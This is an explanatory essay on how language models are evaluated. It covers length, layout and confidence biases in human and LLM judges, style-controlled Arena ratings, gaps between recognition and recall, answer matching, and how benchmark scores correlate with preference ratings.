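Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward padding, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

Longer outputs still tend to win. Among the summaries that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer one won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer one's share of wins fell to 57%.

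People also tend to prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The figure ranged from 57% when the two answers were almost the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. LLM judges seem to prefer longer answers even more strongly than people do. On most criteria in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, a majority of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than human raters did.

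A longer answer often contains more, so these figures don't show that anyone is rewarding length for its own sake. Soumik tried to separate length and formatting from content by building pairs that a fair judge should call a tie. In some pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, both answers had the same content, but one used headings, bullet points and bold text while the other was plain prose. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer or more formatted answer, minus the share in which it picked the other.

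| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

With no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean choosing the formatted version 88% of the time. The effect of length varies by judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers. When Soumik cut an answer off partway, all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padded answers could detect missing content.

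Two people who looked at 30 of the layout pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. The sample is small, but the difference is large. If B learned to divide its answers into steps with headings and A writes plain paragraphs, most of these judges would tend to favor B for the formatting alone.

Layout also has some influence on human voters. On Compar:IA, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, after Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length, vocabulary, other formatting and which model wrote the answer. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 52.6%. The link was much weaker in conversations where the user asked at least one follow-up question. People who stay longer may read more closely, but users chose whether to continue, so other differences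 between the conversations could explain the weaker link.

### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Paid raters marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The raters missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident.

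By contrast, raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more confident. The error-spotting result is harder to explain that way, because the researchers could compare the raters' error reports with their own count.

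### Judges and their own writing

An LLM judge may also favour text that resembles what it would write. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and the early Claude gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. Zheng and colleagues thought the data were too limited to show that judges favour their own answers, partly because GPT-3.5 showed no such preference.

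The evidence that current judges unfairly favour their own answers is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answers in 99.4% of comparisons, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin, so much of that preference was probably deserved. Gemini 3.7 Flash preferred its own in 73.7% of comparisons, although the judges as a group put its answers first only 1.3% of the time. The result also depends on the measure, as Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own answers when it ranked them against others but marked them down slightly when it scored answers one at a time.

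A judge model can favour other models from the same developer as well as its own output. *PRIMEAPE* measured the difference between each judge's verdicts and human labels, then subtracted the same difference for six unrelated judges. By that measure, GPT-5 favoured the older GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. However, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found no overall sign that GPT-5.4 overrated its own work on tasks where a program could check the result. A judge's taste may matter less when an answer is plainly right or wrong.

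If the judge in the preference test comes from the same family as a model that graded B's writing during fine-tuning, B has in effect been trained to score well with a similar judge.

### When raters scored GPT-3.5 above GPT-4o

Raters don't always prefer longer answers. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional scriptwriters to write everyday dialogues, such as a customer cancelling a subscription or a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. At each turn a model saw the conversation so far and wrote the next reply, and five people rated that reply. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got better ratings than its newer GPT-4o, which does better on most benchmarks. Subasic and colleagues then examined 60 turns on which the two models' ratings differed, and found that GPT-4o's replies tended to be wordier and less engaging.

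Raters saw one model's reply beside the scriptwriter's and scored how closely it matched in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to write at that point. They never compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o directly, although Subasic and colleagues describe the result as a preference for the older model. Under the rating instructions, a wordier reply could score at most 3 out of 5 for content, even if it included everything in the scriptwriter's version, so GPT-4o lost points for its tendency to add detail.

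In one published example, a pupil asks how much money Janet has after starting with $5, spending $3 and getting $1.50 back. The scriptwriter's reply gives the answer and offers to explain it. A model's reply reaches the same answer in three numbered steps, and the rater gave it 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest mark for style. A model that had learned to lay out its steps, as B may have, would do badly on this test but could do well on Chatbot Arena.

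### Taking style out of the score

If length and layout sway the votes, an analyst can try to estimate their effect and subtract it. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{B wins})=\sigma(\text{quality gap}+\gamma\times\text{style gap})$$

The style gap is a measured difference between the two answers, such as a difference in length. The coefficient γ is the change in log-odds associated with one unit of that difference, and the analyst estimates γ and the ratings together from all the votes. Because each model sometimes writes the longer answer, the fit can partly separate a preference for length from a preference for one of the models. An analyst can include several features at once. *MedArena* (2026), which collects the preferences of doctors and other clinicians, adjusts for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations.

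Suppose model B's answers average 300 words and model A's average 200. *RSI Arena* defines the length gap as the difference in length divided by the sum, which here is 100/500, or 0.2. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.25 across all comparisons, B's lead in length is 0.8 standard deviations. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.ai, published a length coefficient of about 0.25 in 2024. Multiplying that coefficient by 0.8 gives 0.20.

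B's 58% win rate is 0.32 in log-odds. Length accounts for 0.20 of that, leaving 0.12, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Adjusting for length reduces B's lead from 56 Elo points to 21.

The answer depends heavily on γ. Huang, Wang and colleagues estimated it twice from their own voters, and got 0.17 in one round and 0.39 in the next. B's adjusted win rate would be 55% with the lower value and 50%, a tie, with the higher one.

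Adjustments like this can change the result. Without style control, voters in the first round of *RSI Arena* put NVIDIA's own fine-tuned version of the base model ahead of the best version made by an AI agent, by 1,182 points to 1,161. With style control, the two were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

### Llama 4 on the public leaderboard

Meta's release of its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much a version tuned for voters can differ from the one people receive. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected statements from Meta and LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. The launch text he reproduces from Meta advertised an "experimental chat version" rated 1417 on LMArena, in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version anyone could download was different.

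When users noticed that the public model wrote differently, LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and changed its own policies. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

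Meta hadn't entirely hidden the customisation, because the entry's name contained the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. The published comparisons show that voters can rate two versions with nearly the same name very differently, so it's worth checking exactly which version a published win rate belongs to. The comparisons don't prove that style alone produced the high rating, because the tuning may also have made the model better at conversation.

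### Style as part of quality

A serious objection to removing style from the score is that good organisation is a merit. A child who asks why luster can be judged by eye but hardness can't needs an answer that explains the properties one at a time, with an example for each. Such an answer will usually be longer and may include a list. A regression that attributes its extra votes to length and lists will lower the score of the better explanation.

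The models that voters like best format their answers more, but Zilinskas and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether this is because layout sways voters or because capable models organise their answers better. As an indirect check, they compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If style were only a distraction, controlling for formatting should bring the ranking closer to these benchmarks, but it moved the ranking slightly further from all seven. The changes were too small to rule out chance, so they don't show that style reflects real quality, but they also don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

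In *RSI Arena*, the version trained by the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at first had the lowest rating of the ten. Its median answer was 61 tokens long, perhaps 45 words. After the agent received the votes on its model and trained it further, the median answer grew to 508 tokens, and the model's style-controlled rating went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind. Some of that gain probably came from better answers, since 45 words are often too few to explain anything. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so longer answers aren't necessary for improvement.

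The best evidence comes from experiments, such as Soumik's, that change the style and keep the content fixed. They suggest that most of the LLM judges tested give layout more credit than human readers do. A developer who uses such a judge has good reason to reduce layout's effect on its judgments, but not necessarily to eliminate it.

### What judges can check and what they miss

A reader can tell from the text alone whether an answer addresses the question, follows the instructions or contradicts itself. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, raters marked them lower more than 97% of the time. Agreement between raters on whether an answer refused the request was 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for factual errors.

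Checking a fact takes outside knowledge or effort, and a busy rater may not provide either. In the same study, a separate group of people gave each answer an overall score. Refusals lowered that score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

LLM judges know a great deal, but the answers they grade can also mislead them. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3.

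Today's models are far better at mathematics, but length creates a separate problem. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both LLM judges and reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning in place of a human rater. On most items, the model must rank one better answer above three worse ones. A small reward model had the best overall score, 74.9%, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 just behind. Many of the same models score about as well on RewardBench 2, which has shorter answers, so length may not be the main source of difficulty.

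In *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were better, except on the reasoning questions, which have checkable solutions. A score of 75% therefore largely measures agreement with two other LLM judges. The answers they chose were longer on average than the ones they rejected.

A separate experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. Huang, He and colleagues generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, then inserted false statements into one copy of each and similar but true statements into the other. GPT-4o, acting as judge, picked the true copy less often as the answers got longer, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. A reward model's accuracy fell less with length, but it caught errors near the end more often than errors near the beginning.

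Suppose fine-tuning has made B less accurate about geology. When asked about minerals, it might write six tidy paragraphs with a false sentence about hardness in the third. An LLM judge could miss that sentence and prefer B's answer to a shorter, correct one from A. Giving the judge ARC's answer key would help only a little, because the key for that question is just the word "luster", and the mistake is in the explanation.

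## Are comprehension, recall and good writing separate abilities?

It is only partly right to say that multiple-choice exams measure comprehension and recall while preference tests measure writing. This common explanation for a split like the one between A and B implies that B writes better and A knows slightly more science. In its favor, a language model can often pick out an answer that it fails to produce. But ARC-Challenge tests recall only indirectly, and a good long answer takes knowledge as well as style.

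### One fact, five tasks

The Moon's gravity is the main cause of ocean tides. A tester could build at least five tasks on this fact, each depending mainly on a different ability.

| Ability | Task | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Choose the main cause of tides from wind, rainfall, the Moon's gravity and the Earth's inner heat | Picking the right answer when it is in view |
| Recall | Answer "What is the main cause of ocean tides?" without options | Producing the stored fact |
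| Comprehension | Read a passage about the Moon and tides, then say how a closer Moon would change them | Grasping the passage and what follows from it |
| Composition | Explain to a ten-year-old why most coasts have two high tides a day | Choosing facts, ordering them and making them fit together |
| Style | Present the same explanation as a plain paragraph or as a list with bold headings | Changing the length, layout or tone but not the content |

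The composition task requires more than knowing that the Moon pulls on the water. Someone who knew only that would expect one high tide a day, when the coast faces the Moon. To explain the second, the writer also needs to know that the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side, so the water bulges on both sides. The writer must also decide what to leave out, such as the smaller effect of the Sun. A model could get the first two tasks right and still fail to explain the second tide.

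ARC-Challenge directly tests whether a model can recognize the right answer, since the model only has to select an option, not produce an answer itself. Comprehension and recall also affect the score. Composition and style earn no points, although a model's writing habits can interfere with the scoring.

Multiple-choice questions can test more than memory. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* sorts exam questions by whether they require remembering, understanding, applying or analysing. Questions written by people required applying or analysing more often than those written by AI.

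### What school exams show

Educational researchers have long compared multiple-choice questions with constructed-response questions, which require the pupil to write an answer. If both formats measure the same ability, pupils who do well on one should do well on the other. The observed correlation understates this relation because both scores contain random error, so researchers often correct it:

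$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between the two tests, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.72, and the reliabilities are 0.90 for the multiple-choice test and 0.64 for the written test. The corrected correlation is then about 0.95, so the two tests rank pupils almost identically apart from random error.

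In *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, Rodriguez (2003) pooled 56 corrected correlations between scores on multiple-choice and written questions. The average correlation was close to 1 when the same question appeared in both formats. It was lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written ones were essays.

Individual studies mostly agree that question format makes little difference to what a test measures. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) compared 199 eighth-grade students' answers to questions with the same content in different formats. It found little difference between formats in mathematics, and only weak evidence that the written verbal questions measured something else. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) examined PIRLS and TIMSS, two large international tests of reading and mathematics. Among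 7,581 German pupils, reading scores from each format correlated at about 0.5 with school grades in German, and the two correlations differed by 0.01. For mathematics grades the difference was 0.02, with the higher correlation for multiple choice.

A pupil's multiple-choice score is usually a good guide to how well they would answer the same questions in their own words. It is a weaker guide to how well they write essays, which are the closest school equivalent of the answers in a preference test.

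### Why models can differ from pupils

These correlations describe abilities that people acquired together. A pupil who studies the tides for a week will usually get better at both choosing the right answer and explaining it. A developer can reward a model for only one of these, and a high correlation across people doesn't show whether the other will improve too.

Models also tend to get different questions wrong than people do. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023) tested seven models on a Polish medical exam. Each model's accuracy on a question correlated only weakly (0.20 to 0.29) with the average human score on it. A format that ranks medical students well may therefore work differently for models.

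In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), models generally beat general practitioners on multiple-choice questions but did worse overall on clinical cases, with large weaknesses in diagnosis and treatment decisions. The models did better than experienced doctors at health education, probably because they organised the information well.

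### Answering without the options

A test-taker may find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by noticing how it differs from the other options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options alone reveal. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing would give 10%.

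One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen expands. The answer key gives 0, the only one of the ten options without a unit. A model could earn the point by noticing that. Gemma 3 27B instead calculated about 2.9 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, which was wrong.

Options-only accuracy therefore shows how much information the options contain, but not how much of a model's ordinary score comes from that information. Before the special fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The 41% also doesn't carry over to ARC, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, while ARC's options come from school examiners. Earlier studies found that models beat chance on ARC's options alone, but this would affect the comparison of A and B only if one of them used the clues more.

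Like Balepur and colleagues, Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. In their method, called answer matching, a second language model checks whether the first model's free-form answer means the same as the correct one. The checker doesn't need to solve the problem, so its task is easier than judging without an answer key.

To test the method, Chandak and colleagues graded about 800 free answers from four models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. They used web searches and calculators. They kept only the questions that two graders thought had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

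They measured agreement with Scott's π:

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. π corrects for chance agreement, which keeps a useless grader from scoring well. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks everything correct will agree with the truth on 70% of answers, but its π will be about −0.18.

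On both benchmarks, recent models used as checkers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. LLM judges without the answer key did worse, and multiple-choice marks agreed with the human grades least of all. The differences were also large on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, where software can check free answers:

| How Qwen2.5-7B's answers were marked | Agreement with the correct marks (π) |
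|---|---|
| Separate-option scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| LLM judge without the answer (DeepSeek V3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching (Qwen3 1.7B) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek V3) | 0.98 |

The multiple-choice results here are judged against the marks for the model's free answers. The low figures for multiple choice therefore mean that choosing an option is a poor guide to whether the model can solve the same problem unaided, not that the options were marked wrongly. With all the options shown, 85% of the disagreements were problems that the model got right as multiple choice and wrong as free answers.

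The format also changed how the models ranked. On the filtered questions, several models tuned for conversation, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose in the rankings when they answered freely, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell on MMLU-Pro. Similarly, B might score a point below A on multiple-choice questions but beat it when both answer in their own words.

Many exam questions become vague when the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues lost more than half of their questions this way, and those that remained were more often from science and mathematics than from subjects such as law or history. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without options. Every model did significantly worse without them, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, but some of the fall may come from questions that were unclear without options. The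 smaller models also scored closer to the larger ones when options were present, so a multiple-choice exam can understate differences in recall.

An earlier comparison, *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), tested something closer to recall, although it gets cited as evidence about long answers. It gave three models 100 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care in two formats, multiple-choice and "long-form", but the long-form prompt told them to answer in one sentence. All three were more accurate with options. The correlations between each model's marks in the two formats were 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B.

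These correlations also can't be compared directly with the ones from school exams, because Rodriguez's figures are based on many pupils' total scores, while Li and colleagues used right and wrong marks on individual questions for one model at a time. Such marks can't correlate perfectly if one format is easier. If a model gets 80% right with options and 50% right without them, the highest possible correlation is 0.5, even if every question it answers correctly unaided is also one it gets right with options.

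### Stored but out of reach

When a model can't produce an answer, it may lack the fact or be unable to retrieve it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tried to tell these apart by giving six models definitions and asking for the word. In English, the models failed all 21 attempts at 14.5% to 29.4% of the words. They could still pick most of these words from four options, and among the failures with a clear result, they recognised about eleven words for every one they didn't.

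Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of unilateralism, but it chose "unilateralism" from a list of options regardless of how Xia and colleagues ordered them. When they told it the word began with "u", it gave the right word in all 20 new attempts. Across the English words, supplying the first letter raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points compared with trying again without a hint, and supplying a wrong letter lowered it.

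The results with the hint suggest that the models had stored many of the words, although the letter could also have helped them narrow the search. Recognising a word is weaker evidence that a model had stored it. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a plausible wrong one, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time, so they must often judge which option fits the definition best. People seem to show a much smaller gap between recall and recognition. In an experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, people recognised only 33.7% of the general-knowledge answers they had failed to recall, and guessing would have given 25%.

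Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap for facts. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text before it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when asked in several different ways without reasoning first.

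The models had more trouble recalling a fact when the question reversed the direction in which Wikipedia presents it. A model might say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when the models chose from options, so a multiple-choice exam would have missed this weakness.

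When models designed to reason before answering did so, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. This is surprising, because saying where a band first played takes no calculation. Calderon and colleagues think the extra text mainly helps the model find the fact.

### When the format looks like forgetting

Some apparent failures of recall are really failures to answer in the expected form. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Its scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU hardly changed, but its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without options, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the fine-tuning but was marked wrong on afterwards. In 77% of these cases, the new answer was marked wrong because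 it was too wordy or in the wrong format. When the model was shown four examples of the task, it answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

The remaining cases include real errors, so recall did suffer. But the 21-point drop greatly overstates the loss, because the scoring accepted only answers that exactly matched the key. Part of a measured gap between recognition and recall can therefore come from how the answers are scored.

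In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two abilities by damaging Qwen3-8B through pruning, which sets some of a model's parameters to zero so that it takes less computation to run. They gave the model the same 200 questions in each of nine languages before and after pruning. It answered each question in three ways: freely, freely after seeing four possible answers, and by separate-option scoring. Because the formats started from different accuracies, Wen and colleagues expressed each loss as a share of the accuracy that format could have lost. The average loss was 0.21 for free answers, 0.10 when the model saw possible answers first, and 0.05 for separate-option scoring.

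Wen and colleagues also followed individual questions that the original model answered correctly both in free text and by choosing from options. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer produce it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model always wrote the top one. When they instead drew ten random answers per question, the right one turned up about as often as before pruning (56.3% versus 57.0%).

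Since every prompt contained a passage with the answer, this experiment tests comprehension more than recall. A model can apparently lose the ability to state what a passage says while still picking the right statement from a list. The scoring is strict here too, and "the 15th century" was marked wrong because the key had the Azores being discovered around 1427. The effect did not appear in the smallest Qwen models, which pruning hurt at least as much when they chose from options as when they answered freely.

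These pruning results show that a model's multiple-choice score can hold steady despite a sizeable loss in what the model can write. They don't show that B lost anything, because pruning is different from fine-tuning.

### Facts inside a longer answer

Producing one fact on request is still much easier than writing a good explanation. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested whether models get the same facts right in short and longer answers. The researchers collected five facts on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. Sixteen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered a separate question about each fact, and also answered all five questions on a topic in a single response. An LLM judge compared the answers with the correct ones, and agreed with a human more than 90%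 of the time.

All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time. For almost every model, 73% to 78% of facts received the same mark in both settings. This is less consistent than it sounds, because if a model got 40% right in each setting, two unrelated sets of marks would still agree on 52% of the facts. Most of the agreement came from facts that the models got wrong both times.

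In the combined responses, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing difficulty of handling several requests at once. Accuracy may also have fallen because the model that wrote the questions put the better-known facts first. Asking the same questions in a different order would help to distinguish between these explanations.

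They also found that a correct answer became more likely after a run of correct ones and less likely after a run of errors. Some of this may be the snowballing they describe, in which one mistake leads to another. But since the topics ranged from famous to obscure, a run of correct answers could also mean the model knew the topic.

Errors add up in a long answer even if facts don't interfere with one another. A model that gets each of five facts right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all five right only 59% of the time. These responses were still easier to write than an explanation of the tides, because the prompt listed the facts to include. A model that has to choose the facts itself can also leave out the one that the explanation depends on.

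### Knowledge and writing in A and B

The common explanation would be right about A and B if B's answers contained the same science as A's, expressed more clearly. But other changes could produce the same two scores. For example, fine-tuning might have made B worse at recalling facts about the Moon but left it able to recognise them. Its ARC-Challenge score would not fall, but a careful judge might notice a gap in its explanation of the tides. In that case, the preference test would measure knowledge better than ARC-Challenge.

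Process supervision could also have improved B's recall. If B learned to write out relevant facts before reaching a conclusion, it might retrieve the fact about the far side of the Earth that A leaves out. This is uncertain because Calderon and colleagues studied reasoning before short answers, not training on paragraphs. But a judge who preferred B's explanation because it included that fact would be rewarding correct science.

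The abilities also overlap. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning tend to rank models alike, and a model that misunderstands a question about tides will do badly however the tester poses it. A large improvement in general ability should therefore show up in both tests. Small changes from fine-tuning, like those between A and B, are more likely to affect one ability but not another.

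## Do the two kinds of test usually rank models the same way?

Exam scores and preference scores usually rise together across models that differ widely in general ability. Most of this agreement comes from those large differences, so it is a poor guide to comparing two versions as close as A and B.

### Four models of different sizes

Some of the strongest reported agreement comes from Meta's Llama 2 Chat models. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (2025), Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues tested four of them, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 160 benchmark scores for each model and had paid annotators compare its responses with GPT-3.5's, marking their preference on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparisons covered 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people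 judged each one. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the preference results into 55 categories, such as poetry and career advice, then correlated each category with each benchmark across the four models.

Most of the correlations were strongly positive, and ARC had one of the highest average correlations. But preference scores on safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Preference scores for language help and open questions were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks.

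These results are only weak evidence that a developer could often use ARC in place of a preference test, because the four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so nearly any two measures that improve with size will correlate. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but shoe size is a poor way to tell which of two ten-year-olds knows more words. Similarly, ARC may not predict which of two similarly sized models people would prefer.

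The comparison also covers only four models, and a correlation across so few has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Having 160 benchmarks doesn't help much, because they were all run on the same four models. ARC's high position could therefore be partly luck. OpenBookQA, another set of multiple-choice science questions, had one of the weakest correlations, although Schaeffer and colleagues scored it with a different metric, which may explain some of the gap.

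The paper also looks for patterns in the table of correlations, using a method called singular value decomposition. This breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives each one a strength, its singular value. Only three singular values were above zero, and Schaeffer and colleagues interpret them as three underlying dimensions of performance, with general ability as the largest. They give the maximum possible number as four, one for each model, but for this kind of correlation it is actually three:

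$$r_{ij}=\sum_{m=1}^{4}x_{im}\,y_{jm},\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{4}x_{im}=\sum_{m=1}^{4}y_{jm}=0$$

Here $x_{im}$ is model m's score on benchmark i, and $y_{jm}$ is its preference score in category j. Calculating a correlation means subtracting each measure's average and rescaling, after which the four models' scores on that measure add up to zero. Any three of them then determine the fourth, so there can be at most three independent patterns. Random scores for four models would also produce three, so finding three is not evidence about language models.

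In another test, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict the fourth model's preference scores from its benchmark scores. The predictions were generally close, but this may only show that both kinds of score change fairly smoothly with model size. The researchers also warn that their small sample limits how far the result generalises.

### Larger sets of models

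Studies with more models find weaker agreement. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses conversations from Chatbot Arena, with an LLM judge scoring the answers. Across 106 models, average scores correlated at 0.66 with an index of seven benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in the scores of individual answers, so a preference test needs many prompts to separate two similar models.

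A correlation r can be converted into the chance that two tests put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order. If the scores follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula is

$$P(\text{same order})=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.66, the two tests would rank about 73% of model pairs the same way and disagree on about one pair in four. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* reports correlations of −0.05 to 0.32 for models with at least 70 billion parameters, which correspond to agreement on roughly 48% to 60% of pairs. Agreement seems to weaken when the smaller models are left out, as expected if general ability produces most of the agreement.

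Size can't be the only cause, though. The ten models in *RSI Arena* were all fine-tuned from one base model, and Huang, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.73 between overall benchmark progress and human ratings. These models differed from each other far more than A and B do, and the three with the lowest ratings often gave short answers.

The individual benchmarks in *RSI Arena* varied a great deal:

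| Benchmark | Type of task | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers rated by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers rated by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so neither mathematics benchmark shows a reliable link, positive or negative. Huang, Wang and colleagues point out that reasoning for longer before a short final answer can raise a model's benchmark score but may also make voters like the model less.

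*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also finds that the link depends on the benchmark. It statistically groups benchmarks into eight skills and compares them with Arena ratings for 13 models. General language understanding and answering questions in specialist fields correlated strongly and positively with the ratings, while a skill involving strict logical inference and avoiding bias correlated negatively. The paper attributes this to voters rewarding fluency and apparent confidence more than careful verification. That explanation fits the earlier experiments on confident answers, but 13 models are too few to establish it. The paper also finds only a weak link for GPQA, which had a strong one in *RSI Arena*.

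### Separating the construct from the method

WildBench and human voters may agree so well because both measure how helpful a chat answer is, or because both reward the same features of text, such as length. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for this kind of problem. The tester measures several constructs, called traits, with each of several methods, then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests.

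Suppose a developer wants to measure science knowledge and the ability to explain. For each construct there is a multiple-choice test and a test in which an LLM judge grades written answers. The multiple-choice test of explaining asks the model to pick the clearest of four explanations. Three of the correlations, with invented values, might be:

| Pair of tests | What they share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
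| Knowledge by multiple choice, knowledge by LLM judge | Construct | 0.45 |
| Knowledge by LLM judge, explaining by LLM judge | Method | 0.75 |
| Knowledge by multiple choice, explaining by LLM judge | Neither | 0.30 |

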